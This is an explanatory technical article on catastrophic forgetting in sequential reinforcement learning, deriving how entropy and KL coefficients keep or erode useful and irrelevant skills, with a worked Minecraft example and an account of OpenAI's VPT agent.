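# Forgetting of useful and irrelevant skills in sequential training, and how entropy and KL coefficients control it

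## Sequential training, forgetting and the two coefficients

Sequential training means training one neural network on several objectives in turn, with each phase starting from the previous phase's final weights. Developers train most large language models this way, first to predict text, then to follow instructions, then to earn a reward on tasks such as mathematics or programming. They often train game-playing agents and robots sequentially too. A new phase can damage skills learned in an earlier one, and it can also leave intact old habits that are no longer useful.

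In reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, two numbers influence both effects. The entropy coefficient controls how strongly training pushes the network towards random behaviour. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) coefficient controls how strongly training keeps the network close to a reference, usually an earlier version of itself.

### How reward changes a policy

An agent in a game like Minecraft, where players collect raw materials and turn them into tools, might be trained in two phases. In the first, it earns a reward of 1 whenever an attempt ends with wood in its inventory. In the second, it earns a reward only for smelting iron. Smelting requires a furnace, which is made from stone. Mining stone requires a pickaxe, and the first pickaxe is made from wood. The old skill is therefore the first step of the new task, although gathering wood no longer earns a reward by itself.

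The agent's policy is the function, here a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in a given situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the actions are the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words). Policy-gradient methods, the family of algorithms behind most of the work on language models, let the policy act, look at the reward that followed, and change the weights so that actions with good outcomes become more likely. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reduces the update to one line. With the usual choice of score for an action it reads:

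Δθ ∝ A(s, a) · ∇θ log πθ(a | s)

Here θ stands for the weights, s for the situation, a for the action the agent took, and πθ(a | s) for the probability the policy gave to that action. The gradient term, ∇θ log πθ(a | s), is the direction to move the weights to make the action more likely. The factor A(s, a) is the advantage, which *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) defines as Q(s, a) − V(s). Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect after taking this action, and V(s) is the total reward to expect from the same situation under the policy's usual mix of actions. The update makes the action more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

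Suppose the agent, standing at a tree, chops with probability 0.25 and walks on with probability 0.75. Chopping ends with wood in 90% of attempts. Walking on ends with wood in 10%, because the agent sometimes chops a later tree. The average reward is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3, so chopping has an advantage of +0.6 and walking on has an advantage of −0.2. The update shifts probability from walking to chopping. (In practice nobody knows these averages, and the algorithm estimates them from sampled attempts.)

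When the iron phase begins, it may be that no sampled attempt gets as far as smelting. Every reward is then zero, and so is the average, so every advantage is zero too, apart from estimation error. Chopping earns no credit, even though it is necessary. A period like this, in which almost no attempt earns a reward and reward therefore gives almost no gradient, is called a low-reward stretch. During such a stretch, what happens to the old skill depends on whatever else changes the weights.

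Policy-gradient methods are also mostly on-policy, meaning they train on attempts sampled from the current policy. If an agent stops visiting forests, it no longer generates data about trees.

### Catastrophic forgetting and interference

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described catastrophic forgetting in 1989. They taught a small network the 17 single-digit sums that include a one, then trained it on the sums that include a two. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within five trials on the twos, and to zero by fifteen. The word "catastrophic" distinguishes this from forgetting in people, who lose old associations gradually as they learn new ones.

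French attributes forgetting to the network's use of a single set of weights for everything. For example, suppose a policy computes the log-odds of swinging its tool by adding two weights, one shared across all situations and one specific to the current situation. At a tree, both weights are 1, so the sum is 2 and the agent swings with probability 0.88. The agent then trains in front of a furnace, where swinging breaks the furnace, and this training lowers the shared weight and the furnace weight by 2 each. Back at the tree, the sum is now 0 and the probability of swinging has fallen to 0.50, although the agent saw no trees during the furnace training.

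Interference is a change in behaviour in one situation caused by training on another, and it happens because both use the same weights. A lookup table with a separate entry for every situation would have no interference, but it also wouldn't generalise, since practice at one tree would have no effect on its behaviour at the next. Interference and generalisation both result from sharing weights, which is why nobody has simply engineered interference away.

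Some forgetting happens without interference. An agent that still meets trees every day can lose the habit of chopping them because training changes what it does at trees. Forgetting can also happen without a change of task. Kaplanis, Shanahan and Clopath (2019), in *Policy Consolidation for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a reinforcement learner's data shift even within one task, because its changing policy influences which situations it meets. For example, an agent that has learned to reach the caves quickly spends its later training in caves.

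### Four outcomes

Whether forgetting matters depends on whether the forgotten behaviour is useful or irrelevant to the new objective. A useful skill is an earlier behaviour that the new objective will reward, perhaps only much later. An irrelevant behaviour neither raises nor noticeably lowers reward on the new objective. Suppose the wood phase also gave a small reward for picking flowers near the trees, and the iron phase does not. Picking flowers is then irrelevant in the iron phase, because it takes the agent only a moment and earns no reward.

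| | Kept through the iron phase | Lost during the iron phase |
|---|---|---|
| Useful skill (gathering wood) | The agent can build on it once it learns the later steps | The agent has to rediscover it before it can earn any reward |
| Irrelevant behaviour (picking flowers) | The agent goes on picking flowers for no reason | The agent's behaviour comes to fit the new objective more closely |

Behaviours that clearly lower the new reward don't need a separate row in the table. They have a negative advantage, so the ordinary update removes them as long as the agent keeps trying them and some attempts earn a reward. Flower-picking has an advantage of about zero, and so does wood-gathering during a low-reward stretch. The algorithm therefore cannot distinguish them by reward alone, and any setting that protects one is liable to protect the other.

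This is one reason why less forgetting is not always better. Another is that a model under heavy pressure to stay as it was will also learn little. In the extreme case, a network whose weights never change keeps all its old performance but learns nothing new. *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues, 2018) calls a model's inability to learn a new task intransigence, and measures it against a comparison model trained on the data from all tasks together. If the comparison model scores 0.9 on the newest task and the sequentially trained model scores 0.6, intransigence is 0.3. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the same tension as one between stability (keeping old performance) and plasticity (acquiring new performance).

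### The objective with both terms

The two coefficients enter through terms that developers add to the expected reward. With both in place, training maximises

J(π) = E[reward] + α · H(π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the current policy, H(π) is its entropy, π_ref is the reference policy, α is the entropy coefficient and β is the KL coefficient. The reference policy is usually a frozen copy of the model from before the current phase. Training averages both extra terms over the situations that come up in it. Many runs set one coefficient to zero, and some set both to zero. Notation varies a good deal between papers, and some write β for the entropy coefficient.

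Entropy measures how spread out the policy's choices are. In a single situation it is H = −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each action and the natural logarithm gives a value in nats. A policy that chops or walks on with equal probability has an entropy of 0.693 nats (the logarithm of 2), one that chops 90% of the time has 0.325, and one that always chops has zero.

Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues added the entropy term to improve exploration in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Without it, a policy can settle early on a mediocre action and stop sampling better ones, so training cannot correct the mistake. Mnih and colleagues credit the idea to Ronald Williams and Jing Peng (1991), who found it particularly helpful on tasks that require hierarchical behaviour.

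KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it depends on which of them does the averaging. Reverse KL, the version in the objective above, averages over what the current policy does:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(a) · log [π(a) / π_ref(a)]

Forward KL averages over what the reference policy does:

KL(π_ref ‖ π) = Σ π_ref(a) · log [π_ref(a) / π(a)]

Take a reference policy that chops and walks on with probability 0.5 each, and a current policy that drifts towards always chopping:

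| Current policy (chop / walk on) | Entropy | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.325 | 0.368 | 0.511 |
| 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.056 | 0.637 | 1.614 |
| 0.9999 / 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.692 | 3.912 |

Forward KL grows without bound as the probability of walking on approaches zero. Reverse KL levels off at 0.693 nats, because a policy that rarely walks on rarely samples the action it has lost. This limit is lower for rarer behaviours. If the reference policy takes an action 5% of the time, a policy that drops it and keeps the other actions in the same proportions has a reverse KL of only 0.051 nats. Reverse KL is much more sensitive to new behaviour. Lambert explains in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* that it penalises a policy for putting probability where the reference would not. Ordinary supervised training on a fixed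 dataset minimises forward KL, with the data in place of the reference.

In every row of the table, entropy and reverse KL add up to 0.693. When the reference policy is completely random, in other words, penalising reverse KL and rewarding entropy amount to the same thing. For any other reference the penalty splits into two parts:

−β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β · H(π) + β · E[log π_ref(a)]

The first part of the KL penalty is an entropy bonus of weight β. The second part rewards actions that are likely under the reference policy, averaged over the current policy's actions. If the reference policy chops 95% of the time, an entropy bonus alone pulls the current policy towards 50%, while the KL penalty pulls it towards 95%. The policy that maximises the whole objective is a reweighted version of the reference policy, given by an exact formula.

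The KL term came from control theory, and Natasha Jaques and colleagues brought it to sequence generation in *Sequence Tutor* (2016), where a new model maximises a reward while staying close to one already trained on data. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied it to a pretrained language model in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) and gave several reasons. The term acts as an entropy bonus, as the split above shows, keeps the text coherent and on topic when the human raters judge only style, and keeps the policy in the range where the reward is valid. The last reason matters because their reward came from a second network that imitates human judgements. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same reason, that a policy that maximises only a learned reward may exploit the errors in it. Ziegler and colleagues did not list keeping skills from earlier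 training as a reason. To the extent that the penalty preserves those skills, it does so as a side effect of staying close to a model that had them.

In practice, training estimates the penalty from the tokens the current policy produces, by comparing each token's log-probability under the two models. The penalty therefore applies directly only to prompts in the current training data, and affects behaviour on other prompts only through the shared weights.

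β need not stay fixed during a run. Ziegler and colleagues sometimes set a target for the divergence and let β rise or fall by up to 2% per step to meet it. It can also be zero: Lambert reports that many recent recipes for reasoning models and tool-using agents leave the penalty out, in one case to speed up improvement on the reward.

Some algorithms contain a different KL term that is easy to confuse with this one. One version of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method, penalises divergence from the policy at the start of each update. This limits the size of each update, but a long series of small updates can still carry the policy far from where the phase began, because the reference policy changes with each update. Kaplanis and colleagues describe this penalty as preventing forgetting at a very short timescale, and their own method adds penalties that tie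 the policy to several of its earlier versions.

### Measuring forgetting

The simplest measure of forgetting compares the score on a task at the end of training on it with the score on the same task after the whole sequence. Pan and colleagues subtract the second score from the first, count any improvement as zero forgetting, and average over all tasks but the last. For the agent in the example, this means testing how often it gathers wood at the end of the wood phase and again at the end of the iron phase.

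The alternative is to measure the drop from the best score reached so far. Chaudhry and colleagues argue for this version with an example of four tasks, in which accuracy on the first task is 0.7, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 after successive phases. The drop is 0.2 from the end of the first phase but 0.3 from the best score, because the second phase improved the old skill before later phases damaged it. However, the maximum of many noisy test scores tends to overstate how good the model ever was, and testing more often makes this worse.

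Papers use both, and *Brain-Inspired Hierarchical Modularity for General Continual Learning* (2026) reports them side by side. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026), on robot-control models, measures forgetting from the score just after training, since each task comes up only once. It also reports a score on held-out tasks, because such models can do many things before the sequence starts and may lose those abilities too.

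A low score does not prove that the skill is gone from the weights. Early researchers also measured how long a network took to relearn the old material, and French notes that networks that seemed to have forgotten everything could often, but not always, relearn it very quickly. If an agent will need wood again, losing a skill it can recover in a few attempts matters much less than losing one it must learn from scratch.

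All these measures are calculated from a score, so they can miss irrelevant behaviour. An agent that still stops for every flower may gather as much wood and smelt as much iron as one that does not. Checking whether the habit survived requires counting how often the agent stops for flowers.

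## A two-action example: what each coefficient keeps and how fast the rest is lost

An agent standing at a tree can chop it or walk on. With only two actions, the objective with entropy and KL terms has an exact solution, which shows how α and β each affect a skill that currently earns no reward. The figures below are calculated from the equations, not measured.

### Deriving the equation

Let p be the probability of the skilled action, chopping. The policy stores its preference as the log-odds ℓ = ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 at p = 0.5, 2.94 at p = 0.95 and 6.91 at p = 0.999. Let Δ be the reward advantage of chopping, meaning the expected reward after chopping minus the expected reward after walking on. When chopping led to wood in 90% of attempts and walking on in 10%, Δ was 0.8. Leaving out a constant, the objective is

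J = p·Δ + α·H(p) − β·KL(p ‖ p_ref)

A small change in p changes the reward term at rate Δ. It changes the entropy at rate ln((1 − p)/p), which is −ℓ, and the reverse KL at rate ln(p/p_ref) − ln((1 − p)/(1 − p_ref)), which is ℓ − ℓ_ref. Training adjusts ℓ and not p directly, and a small change in ℓ changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. Gradient ascent with learning rate η therefore moves the log-odds at the speed

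dℓ/dt = η · p(1 − p) · [Δ − αℓ − β(ℓ − ℓ_ref)]

where t counts updates. The KL term hides one complication. It contains the logarithm of the policy's own probability, so its gradient has a part that the reward's gradient lacks, as *Advantage Matching* (2026) sets out for the general case. Here that part is p·(1/p) − (1 − p)·(1/(1 − p)), which is zero. An algorithm can therefore treat the penalty as a negative reward of β·log(π/π_ref) on each action it samples.

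In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) treat each prompt as a choice between good and bad solutions and derive the same p(1 − p) factor for language models that learn from automatically checked answers. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks with deliberately corrupted rewards. Accuracy rose when the checker was better than chance and fell when it was worse, which supports the direction of drift their equation predicts but gives little evidence about its speed.

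The policy stops moving when the bracket is zero, which gives the resting point

ℓ* = (Δ + βℓ_ref) / (α + β)

The bracket is positive below ℓ* and negative above it, so the policy approaches ℓ* from either side. Rad and colleagues prove the matching result for their model. For any β above zero, there is exactly one resting point strictly between 0 and 1, and training reaches it from any starting point in that interval. With reward alone, their model goes to 0 or 1.

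### More than two actions

The same reasoning works for any number of actions. At the maximum, the quantity Q(a) − α·log π(a) − β·log[π(a)/π_ref(a)] must be equal for every action, because otherwise shifting a little probability from one action to another would raise J. Solving for π gives

π*(a) ∝ π_ref(a)^(β/(α+β)) · exp(Q(a)/(α+β))

When α = 0, the exponent on the reference is 1, and the formula matches the one for multi-step tasks in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2026). In those tasks, Q must include future penalties and bonuses as well as rewards.

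An entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty towards the uniform policy, so the objective pulls the policy towards uniform with weight α and towards the reference with weight β. When all actions earn the same reward, the policy converges to a geometric average of the two, weighted by α and β.

The formula also sets a minimum probability for every action. If α is zero and the values of the actions in a situation differ by at most R, no action's probability falls below e^(−R/β) times its reference probability. For R = 1, this minimum is about 0.7% of the reference probability when β = 0.2, but only about 2 × 10⁻²² of it when β = 0.02, which is too small to protect the action in practice. *Mixing Regularization for Average-Reward Q-Learning and Q-Planning* (Roger, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar minimum to prove that an agent keeps exploring. The paper finds that a heavier penalty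 speeds up convergence but takes the agent to a solution further from the best one.

### What survives a low-reward stretch

Suppose the wood phase left the agent chopping with probability 0.95, and the iron phase begins with a stretch in which no attempt earns anything. Then Δ = 0 and the resting point is

ℓ* = [β/(α + β)] · ℓ_ref

The ratio β/(α + β) is the share of the log-odds that remains without reward. The table shows the value at which p settles for three settings, including a KL coefficient of 0.2, which OpenAI used for its 2022 Minecraft agent, VPT. The last column shows the chance of completing a skill that requires 20 correct choices in a row, each made with probability p.

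| Setting | Share of log-odds kept | p at rest | Chance of completing 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy, for comparison | 1 | 0.95 | 0.36 |
| α = 0.01, β = 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.943 | 0.31 |
| α = β | 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.016 |
| α = 0.01, β = 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.00000095 |

With α = β, the agent completes the whole skill once in 62 attempts instead of once in three, because the drop from 0.95 to 0.81 at each step compounds. With no KL penalty, it completes the skill about once in a million attempts. An agent that can recover from some mistakes would lose less than this.

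The collapse also weakens the reward signal that could reverse it. If the only reward, worth 1, comes at the end of the 20 steps, the advantage of the right choice at the first step is the probability of getting the remaining 19 right. This probability is 0.38 for the reference policy, 0.020 at p = 0.81 and about 0.000002 at p = 0.5. An agent that has drifted to 0.5 gets almost no signal to relearn the skill, even after the reward becomes available, because it almost never samples a success.

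Without reward, a KL penalty cannot raise an agent's success rate at a skill above that of the reference policy. An agent that completed the skill in 36% of attempts at the end of the wood phase will complete it in at most 36% during the low-reward stretch, however large β is.

### How fast the skill decays

A low-reward stretch has an end, so the speed of the decay matters as well as its destination. With Δ = 0 the equation becomes

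dℓ/dt = −η · (α + β) · p(1 − p) · (ℓ − ℓ*)

The policy approaches its resting point at a speed proportional to the learning rate times α + β, so multiplying both coefficients by ten gets it there ten times as fast without moving the resting point. With β = 0, a small enough α does no noticeable damage before rewards arrive. At η = 1, the probability takes about 780 updates to fall from 0.95 to 0.81 when α = 0.01, and about 78,000 when α = 0.0001.

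The factor p(1 − p) shrinks as p approaches 1, so confident habits fade more slowly. It is 0.25 at p = 0.5, 0.0475 at p = 0.95 and 0.001 at p = 0.999. The entropy bonus pulls harder on the log-odds when they are large, but not nearly enough to compensate. With α = 0.01 and β = 0, p takes about 17,000 updates to fall from 0.999 to 0.95, roughly 22 times as long as it takes to fall from 0.95 to 0.81. An agent can therefore look stable for most of a low-reward stretch and then lose the skill in a small fraction of that time.

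The same factor slows learning. Rad and colleagues find that training makes the most progress on prompts the model solves about half the time, and very little on prompts it almost always or almost never solves.

The strength of this slowdown depends on the algorithm. The equation assumes plain gradient steps on the log-odds. A natural-gradient method measures the size of a step by how much the policy changes, which cancels the factor that causes the slowdown. Rad and colleagues use the natural gradient for their KL term, so the log-odds return to the reference at the rate β(ℓ − ℓ_ref) whatever p is. Applied to the entropy bonus with α = 0.01, the same rule lowers a habit's probability from 0.999 to 0.95 in about 85 updates instead of 17,000. The resting point is the same under both rules. Widely used optimisers such as Adam can also weaken the slowdown, because they rescale each weight's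 gradient by its recent size.

### Irrelevant behaviour

Now let p be the probability that the agent stops to pick flowers, a habit it also learned in the wood phase and performs 95% of the time. Flowers earn nothing in the iron phase, so Δ = 0. The equation and numbers are the same as for chopping, so reward never removes the habit, and a KL coefficient of 0.2 holds it at 0.943. An entropy bonus by itself lowers the probability only to 0.5, so it doesn't remove the habit either.

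Removing the habit requires a negative Δ, meaning that the habit must reduce reward. Setting ℓ* = 0 gives the Δ that brings the habit down to p = 0.5, which is −βℓ_ref, or −0.59 for β = 0.2. This value doesn't depend on the entropy coefficient because the entropy bonus has zero gradient at p = 0.5. With the same β and α = 0.01, bringing the habit down to 0.05 takes Δ = −1.21, a loss larger than the whole reward if smelting iron earns 1. Without the KL penalty, Δ = −0.03 is enough. Picking flowers takes only a moment, so its real Δ might be −0.01, which at β = 0.2 lowers its probability only from 0.943 to 0.940.

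The equation does suggest one way to separate the two behaviours. Compare a useful skill with Δ = 0 and a wasteful habit with a small cost c, both at 0.95 in the reference policy. At rest their log-odds differ by c/(α + β). The ratio of the coefficients sets how much of the useful skill survives, and their sum sets how much a small cost counts, so a developer can shrink the sum while holding the ratio fixed:

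| α | β | Useful skill, no cost | Habit with a cost of 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.943 | 0.935 |
| 0.0005 | 0.01 | 0.943 | 0.487 |

The drawback of the smaller coefficients is that the pull back to the resting point is 20 times weaker, so any other influence on the weights moves the skill further. A habit that doesn't reduce reward at all stays at 0.943 in both rows.

Only the size of the coefficients relative to the rewards matters. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on the resting point as dividing both coefficients by ten, so a β of 0.2 may be a much weaker penalty in one paper than in another. Some algorithms also change the reward scale during training. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Rad and colleagues analyse, scores each answer against others to the same prompt and divides by the standard deviation of their rewards. If good answers earn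 1 and bad ones earn 0, this turns a reward gap of 1 into a gap of 2 when half the answers succeed and about 10 when 1% do. The same β is then about five times weaker, relative to reward, on the harder prompt.

At the other extreme, when β is very large, the reference policy is already close to optimal for the penalised objective, so training can improve it very little. Liu proves that, with rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the reference policy's value under this objective is at most H³/(8β) below the best achievable value, where H is roughly the number of steps over which rewards count.

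### Forward KL

Replacing the reverse KL penalty with forward KL changes the pull on a skill that is nearly gone. The slope of KL(p_ref ‖ p) with respect to p is (p − p_ref)/(p(1 − p)). The p(1 − p) in the denominator cancels the one that comes from converting p to log-odds, which leaves a contribution to dℓ/dt of

η · β · (p_ref − p)

for forward KL, against η · β · p(1 − p) · (ℓ_ref − ℓ) for reverse KL. With p_ref = 0.95 and both η and β left out, the two pulls are:

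| Current p | Pull from reverse KL | Pull from forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.067 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.85 |
| 0.01 | 0.075 | 0.94 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0012 | 0.95 |

Forward and reverse KL have nearly the same effect when the policy is close to the reference. During a low-reward stretch with α = 0.01 and β = 0.2, forward KL keeps the skill's probability at 0.942 and reverse KL keeps it at 0.943. Once that probability has fallen to one in ten thousand, forward KL pulls it back toward the reference nearly 800 times as strongly as reverse KL does.

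Forward KL also makes irrelevant behaviour harder to remove. Again with α = 0.01 and β = 0.2, reducing the probability of the flower habit to 0.01 takes a reward penalty of about 1.6 under reverse KL and about 19 under forward KL. Forward KL is less convenient to compute, too, because it needs either samples from the reference policy or a sum over all possible actions. That sum is easy for two actions but impossible for all the answers a language model could write.

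### When the reference is the previous policy

The calculations so far assume a frozen reference. The penalty inside PPO instead uses a moving one, the policy just before each update. Write λ for the weight of such a penalty and τ for the weight of the entropy bonus, and suppose each update finds the best policy exactly for the current value estimates q_k. The closed-form solution then gives

π_(k+1) ∝ π_k^(λ/(λ+τ)) · exp(q_k/(λ+τ))

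π_k has the same form, with π_(k−1) and q_(k−1) in it, and so on back to the start. If the first policy was uniform, substituting repeatedly gives

π_(k+1) ∝ exp( [q_k + c·q_(k−1) + c²·q_(k−2) + …] / (λ+τ) ), with c = λ/(λ+τ)

The policy therefore depends on all past value estimates, and each update discounts the old ones by the factor λ/(λ + τ). *Leverage the Average* (Vieillard, Kozuno and colleagues, 2020) established this result. With λ = 0.1 and τ = 0.01, the factor is 0.91, and an old estimate loses half its influence in about 7 updates. With λ = 0.99 and τ = 0.01, the factor is 0.99, and the half-life is about 69 updates. With no entropy bonus (τ = 0), the factor is 1, and updates do not discount old estimates.

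For the agent at the tree, Δ = 0, so each update multiplies the log-odds by c. From p = 0.95, the probability falls after 50 updates to 0.51 with the shorter half-life and 0.86 with the longer one. After 500 updates, it is close to 0.5 in both cases. A frozen reference with α = 0.01 and β = 0.2 would keep the probability at 0.943 indefinitely, whereas a moving reference only delays the loss, unless τ is zero. This fits Kaplanis and colleagues' remark that the penalty inside PPO prevents forgetting only over very short timescales. A run that resets its reference occasionally falls between the frozen and moving cases.

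Vieillard and colleagues studied why KL penalties help on a single, unchanging task, rather than how they affect forgetting. Their explanation is that errors in successive value estimates partly cancel when the policy averages over those estimates. They used small, randomly generated decision problems and sampled one transition per state and action at each iteration. Ordinary value iteration failed to converge, but the version with a KL penalty converged. When an entropy bonus is also added, the average mainly covers recent estimates. In that case, a factor closer to 1 gave better final performance but slower initial progress.

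Discounting old estimates can help even on a single task. Kozuno, Yang and colleagues (2022) show in *KL-Entropy-Regularized RL with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal* that the KL term makes the method more robust to sampling error, and that the entropy term speeds up convergence by making the effect of poor early estimates decay exponentially. Their theorems set the discount factor for old estimates to either γ or 1 − (1 − γ)², where γ is the task's discount factor for future rewards. For γ = 0.99, the half-lives are 69 and about 6,900 updates, respectively.

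When the task changes, the old estimates describe the previous task and are no longer noisy measurements of the right quantity. A long memory then keeps both the value of wood, which the agent will need, and the value of flowers, which it won't. Vieillard and colleagues also require an exact solution at every update in their proofs, and they point out that neural networks don't satisfy this condition. The half-lives are therefore at best a guide for a trained network.

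### What the example leaves out

The equation describes the average update, but real updates rely on samples. Suppose half of all attempts earn a reward of 1 for reasons unrelated to the flowers, and each update uses 16 attempts in which the agent passes the flowers once. At p = 0.95, chance alone then moves the log-odds by about 0.027η per update, up or down. An entropy coefficient of 0.01 moves them by only 0.0014η, but always in the same direction. Because the random steps partly cancel, the entropy effect overtakes the noise after about 380 updates. Rad and colleagues compare this noise to genetic drift, in which a small population can lose a gene by chance. If both coefficients are zero, an idle skill can disappear in the same way even though Δ is zero, and nothing pulls it back.

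Errors in the reward shrink Δ. A checker that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones turns a true gap of 1 into a gap of 0.6. Rad and colleagues conclude that such errors slow training but do not change where it ends, as long as the checker is better than chance. With an entropy or KL term, the errors also change where training ends, because ℓ* depends on Δ.

Adding a third action can also break the rule that reward doesn't change the relative probabilities of equally good behaviours. Suppose the agent has two equally good ways of gathering wood, with probabilities 0.5 and 0.3, and a useless one with probability 0.2. Both good methods have an advantage of +0.2 over the policy's average, but the update to each is proportional to how often the agent samples it. The log-odds between them therefore shift towards the more common method by η × 0.2 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.04η per update.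 Rad and colleagues show that without regularisation, the good solution that was most likely at the start eventually takes all the probability. A reverse KL penalty pulls the mixture of good solutions back towards the mixture in the reference policy.

The example also leaves out shared weights, which is a larger omission. Suppose training at the furnace lowers the log-odds of chopping by 0.01 per update through interference, with η = 1, α = 0.01 and β = 0.2. If the agent still meets trees as often as before, the KL penalty counteracts the interference, and the probability of chopping settles at about 0.905 instead of 0.943. But the entropy and KL terms together can raise the log-odds by at most about 0.16 per update, so stronger interference drives the probability to zero. Even when interference is only 0.01 per update, the penalty cannot restore chopping once its probability has fallen below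 about 0.006, because the gradient of reverse KL is very small at such low probabilities.

If the agent no longer encounters trees, none of the terms on the right-hand side of the equation apply to that situation. Interference of 0.01 per update then lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.5 in about 290 updates, whatever the value of β. Without interference, the skill would not change.

This also complicates the 20-step calculation, which assumed that all the steps decay together. An agent must get 19 choices right to reach step 20, so once the probability of each correct choice has drifted to 0.5, it reaches that step about once in 500,000 attempts. The entropy bonus then erodes the late steps very little, and the KL penalty does almost nothing to protect them. If interference doesn't damage them, they may still be intact in the weights, and an agent that relearns the early steps could recover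 the rest quickly.

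## Minecraft, 2022: skills lost before they earned a reward

The wood-and-iron agent in the examples so far is a simplified version of a real one. In June 2022 OpenAI published an agent that plays Minecraft with a mouse and keyboard, as a person does, and sometimes crafts a diamond pickaxe, one of the hardest tools to obtain. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, trained it first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. The agent learned to obtain diamonds when reinforcement learning included a KL penalty towards the imitation-trained policy. Without the penalty, it never progressed beyond making a crafting table, and they concluded that it had probably forgotten skills it had not yet had a chance to use.

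### Three phases of training

The controls make the game very hard to learn by trial and error. The agent chooses an action 20 times per second, and an agent already facing a tree must choose the attack action 60 times in a row to collect one log. An agent that attacked with probability one half at each step would collect a log about once in 10¹⁸ attempts.

The first phase was therefore imitation. Online videos show what players saw but not which keys they pressed, so Baker and colleagues paid contractors to play while software recorded their actions. They trained one network on 1,962 hours of these recordings to infer each action from the frames before and after it, then used it to label about 70,000 hours of online video. A second network learned from the labeled video to predict a player's next action from past frames alone. This network, the foundation model, chops trees, makes planks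 and occasionally builds a crafting table, the workbench needed to make most tools. It builds 0.19 tables per hour of play, while the contractors built 5.44. It also swims, hunts animals, and picks flowers and makes dye from them.

In the second phase, Baker and colleagues trained the model to imitate a narrower set of videos. They selected about 3,000 hours of footage from the opening minutes of videos whose descriptions suggested a player starting in a new world. The resulting early-game model built 2.5 times as many crafting tables as the foundation model and collected 4.3 times as many logs, but it showed no new behaviours.

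The third phase used reinforcement learning to train the model to obtain a diamond pickaxe. Each episode began in a new world with an empty inventory and lasted ten minutes, or 12,000 actions. Training ran for about 1.4 million episodes, which would take over 230,000 hours at normal game speed. The algorithm was phasic policy gradient, a variant of PPO with extra training for the value estimates.

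### A reward for every item, and still a sparse one

Baker and colleagues rewarded every item on the way to the diamond pickaxe, because a reward for the pickaxe alone would have given the agent nothing to learn from. They sorted the items into four tiers, with base rewards of 1, 2, 4 and 8, and divided each item's base reward by the quantity a player would need. A log, for example, earns 1/8, up to a limit of eight logs. Without this division, the agent could earn more from making planks in bulk than from building the one crafting table it needs.

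| Tier | Items, with the number rewarded | Most the tier can earn |
|---|---|---|
| Wood and stone | Logs (8), planks (20), sticks (16), crafting table (1), wooden pickaxe (1), cobblestone (11), stone pickaxe (1), furnace (1) | 8 |
| Coal | Coal (5), torches (16) | 4 |
| Iron | Iron ore (3), iron ingots (3), iron pickaxe (1) | 12 |
| Diamond | Diamonds (8/3 each), diamond pickaxes (8 each) | No limit |

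Even so, thousands of actions can separate one reward from the next. Human players often need more than 10,000 actions to find a diamond after making an iron pickaxe, which is over eight minutes of a ten-minute episode.

The reward for one item can also encourage behavior that makes the next item harder to get. The quickest way to earn the cobblestone reward is to dig straight down as soon as the wooden pickaxe is ready, leaving the crafting table behind. But the next item, a stone pickaxe, requires a crafting table. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that imitating people helps here because they plan ahead and tend not to abandon tools they will need later.

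### How an unused skill disappears

Baker and colleagues give smelting as an example of a skill at risk. The foundation model never got as far as smelting an iron ingot when it played by itself, but its training videos included players using furnaces. It may therefore have a latent ability to smelt, meaning that it would have some chance of smelting ore if it reached a furnace with ore and fuel.

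The ability to smelt iron earns no reward until the agent has learned to gather wood, make pickaxes, mine stone, build a furnace and find iron. Interference from learning those steps may destroy the ability before then.

The agent could lose the skill of making a wooden pickaxe in a second way. The early-game model already builds crafting tables, so the agent regularly reaches the point where it could make a pickaxe, but it rarely or never does. Training on what the agent does at the crafting table can therefore directly change its small probability of making one, in addition to any change from interference.

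### Imitating people instead of acting at random

Reinforcement learning runs commonly include an entropy bonus. Baker and colleagues used one with a coefficient of 0.01 when they trained a network from random weights. For the pretrained models, they replaced it with a KL penalty towards the frozen pretrained policy.

Baker and colleagues accept that random exploration works when problems are small or rewards are frequent. In Minecraft, however, random keypresses do not even produce a log. The researchers assume that the pretrained policy is much more likely than random exploration to take sequences of actions that lead to new situations, so an agent with no preference between actions should do what the pretrained policy would do. OpenAI wrote in its announcement of the work that emulating human behaviour is probably much more helpful than acting randomly.

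The entropy coefficient α is zero, and the KL coefficient β starts at 0.2. Baker and colleagues write the penalty as KL(π_pt, π_θ), with the pretrained policy first. By the usual convention this is forward KL, which pushes strongly to restore behaviours that the current policy has almost lost. It is practical to compute because the network assigns a probability to each of 8,461 button combinations and 121 mouse movements, and a program can sum over all of them.

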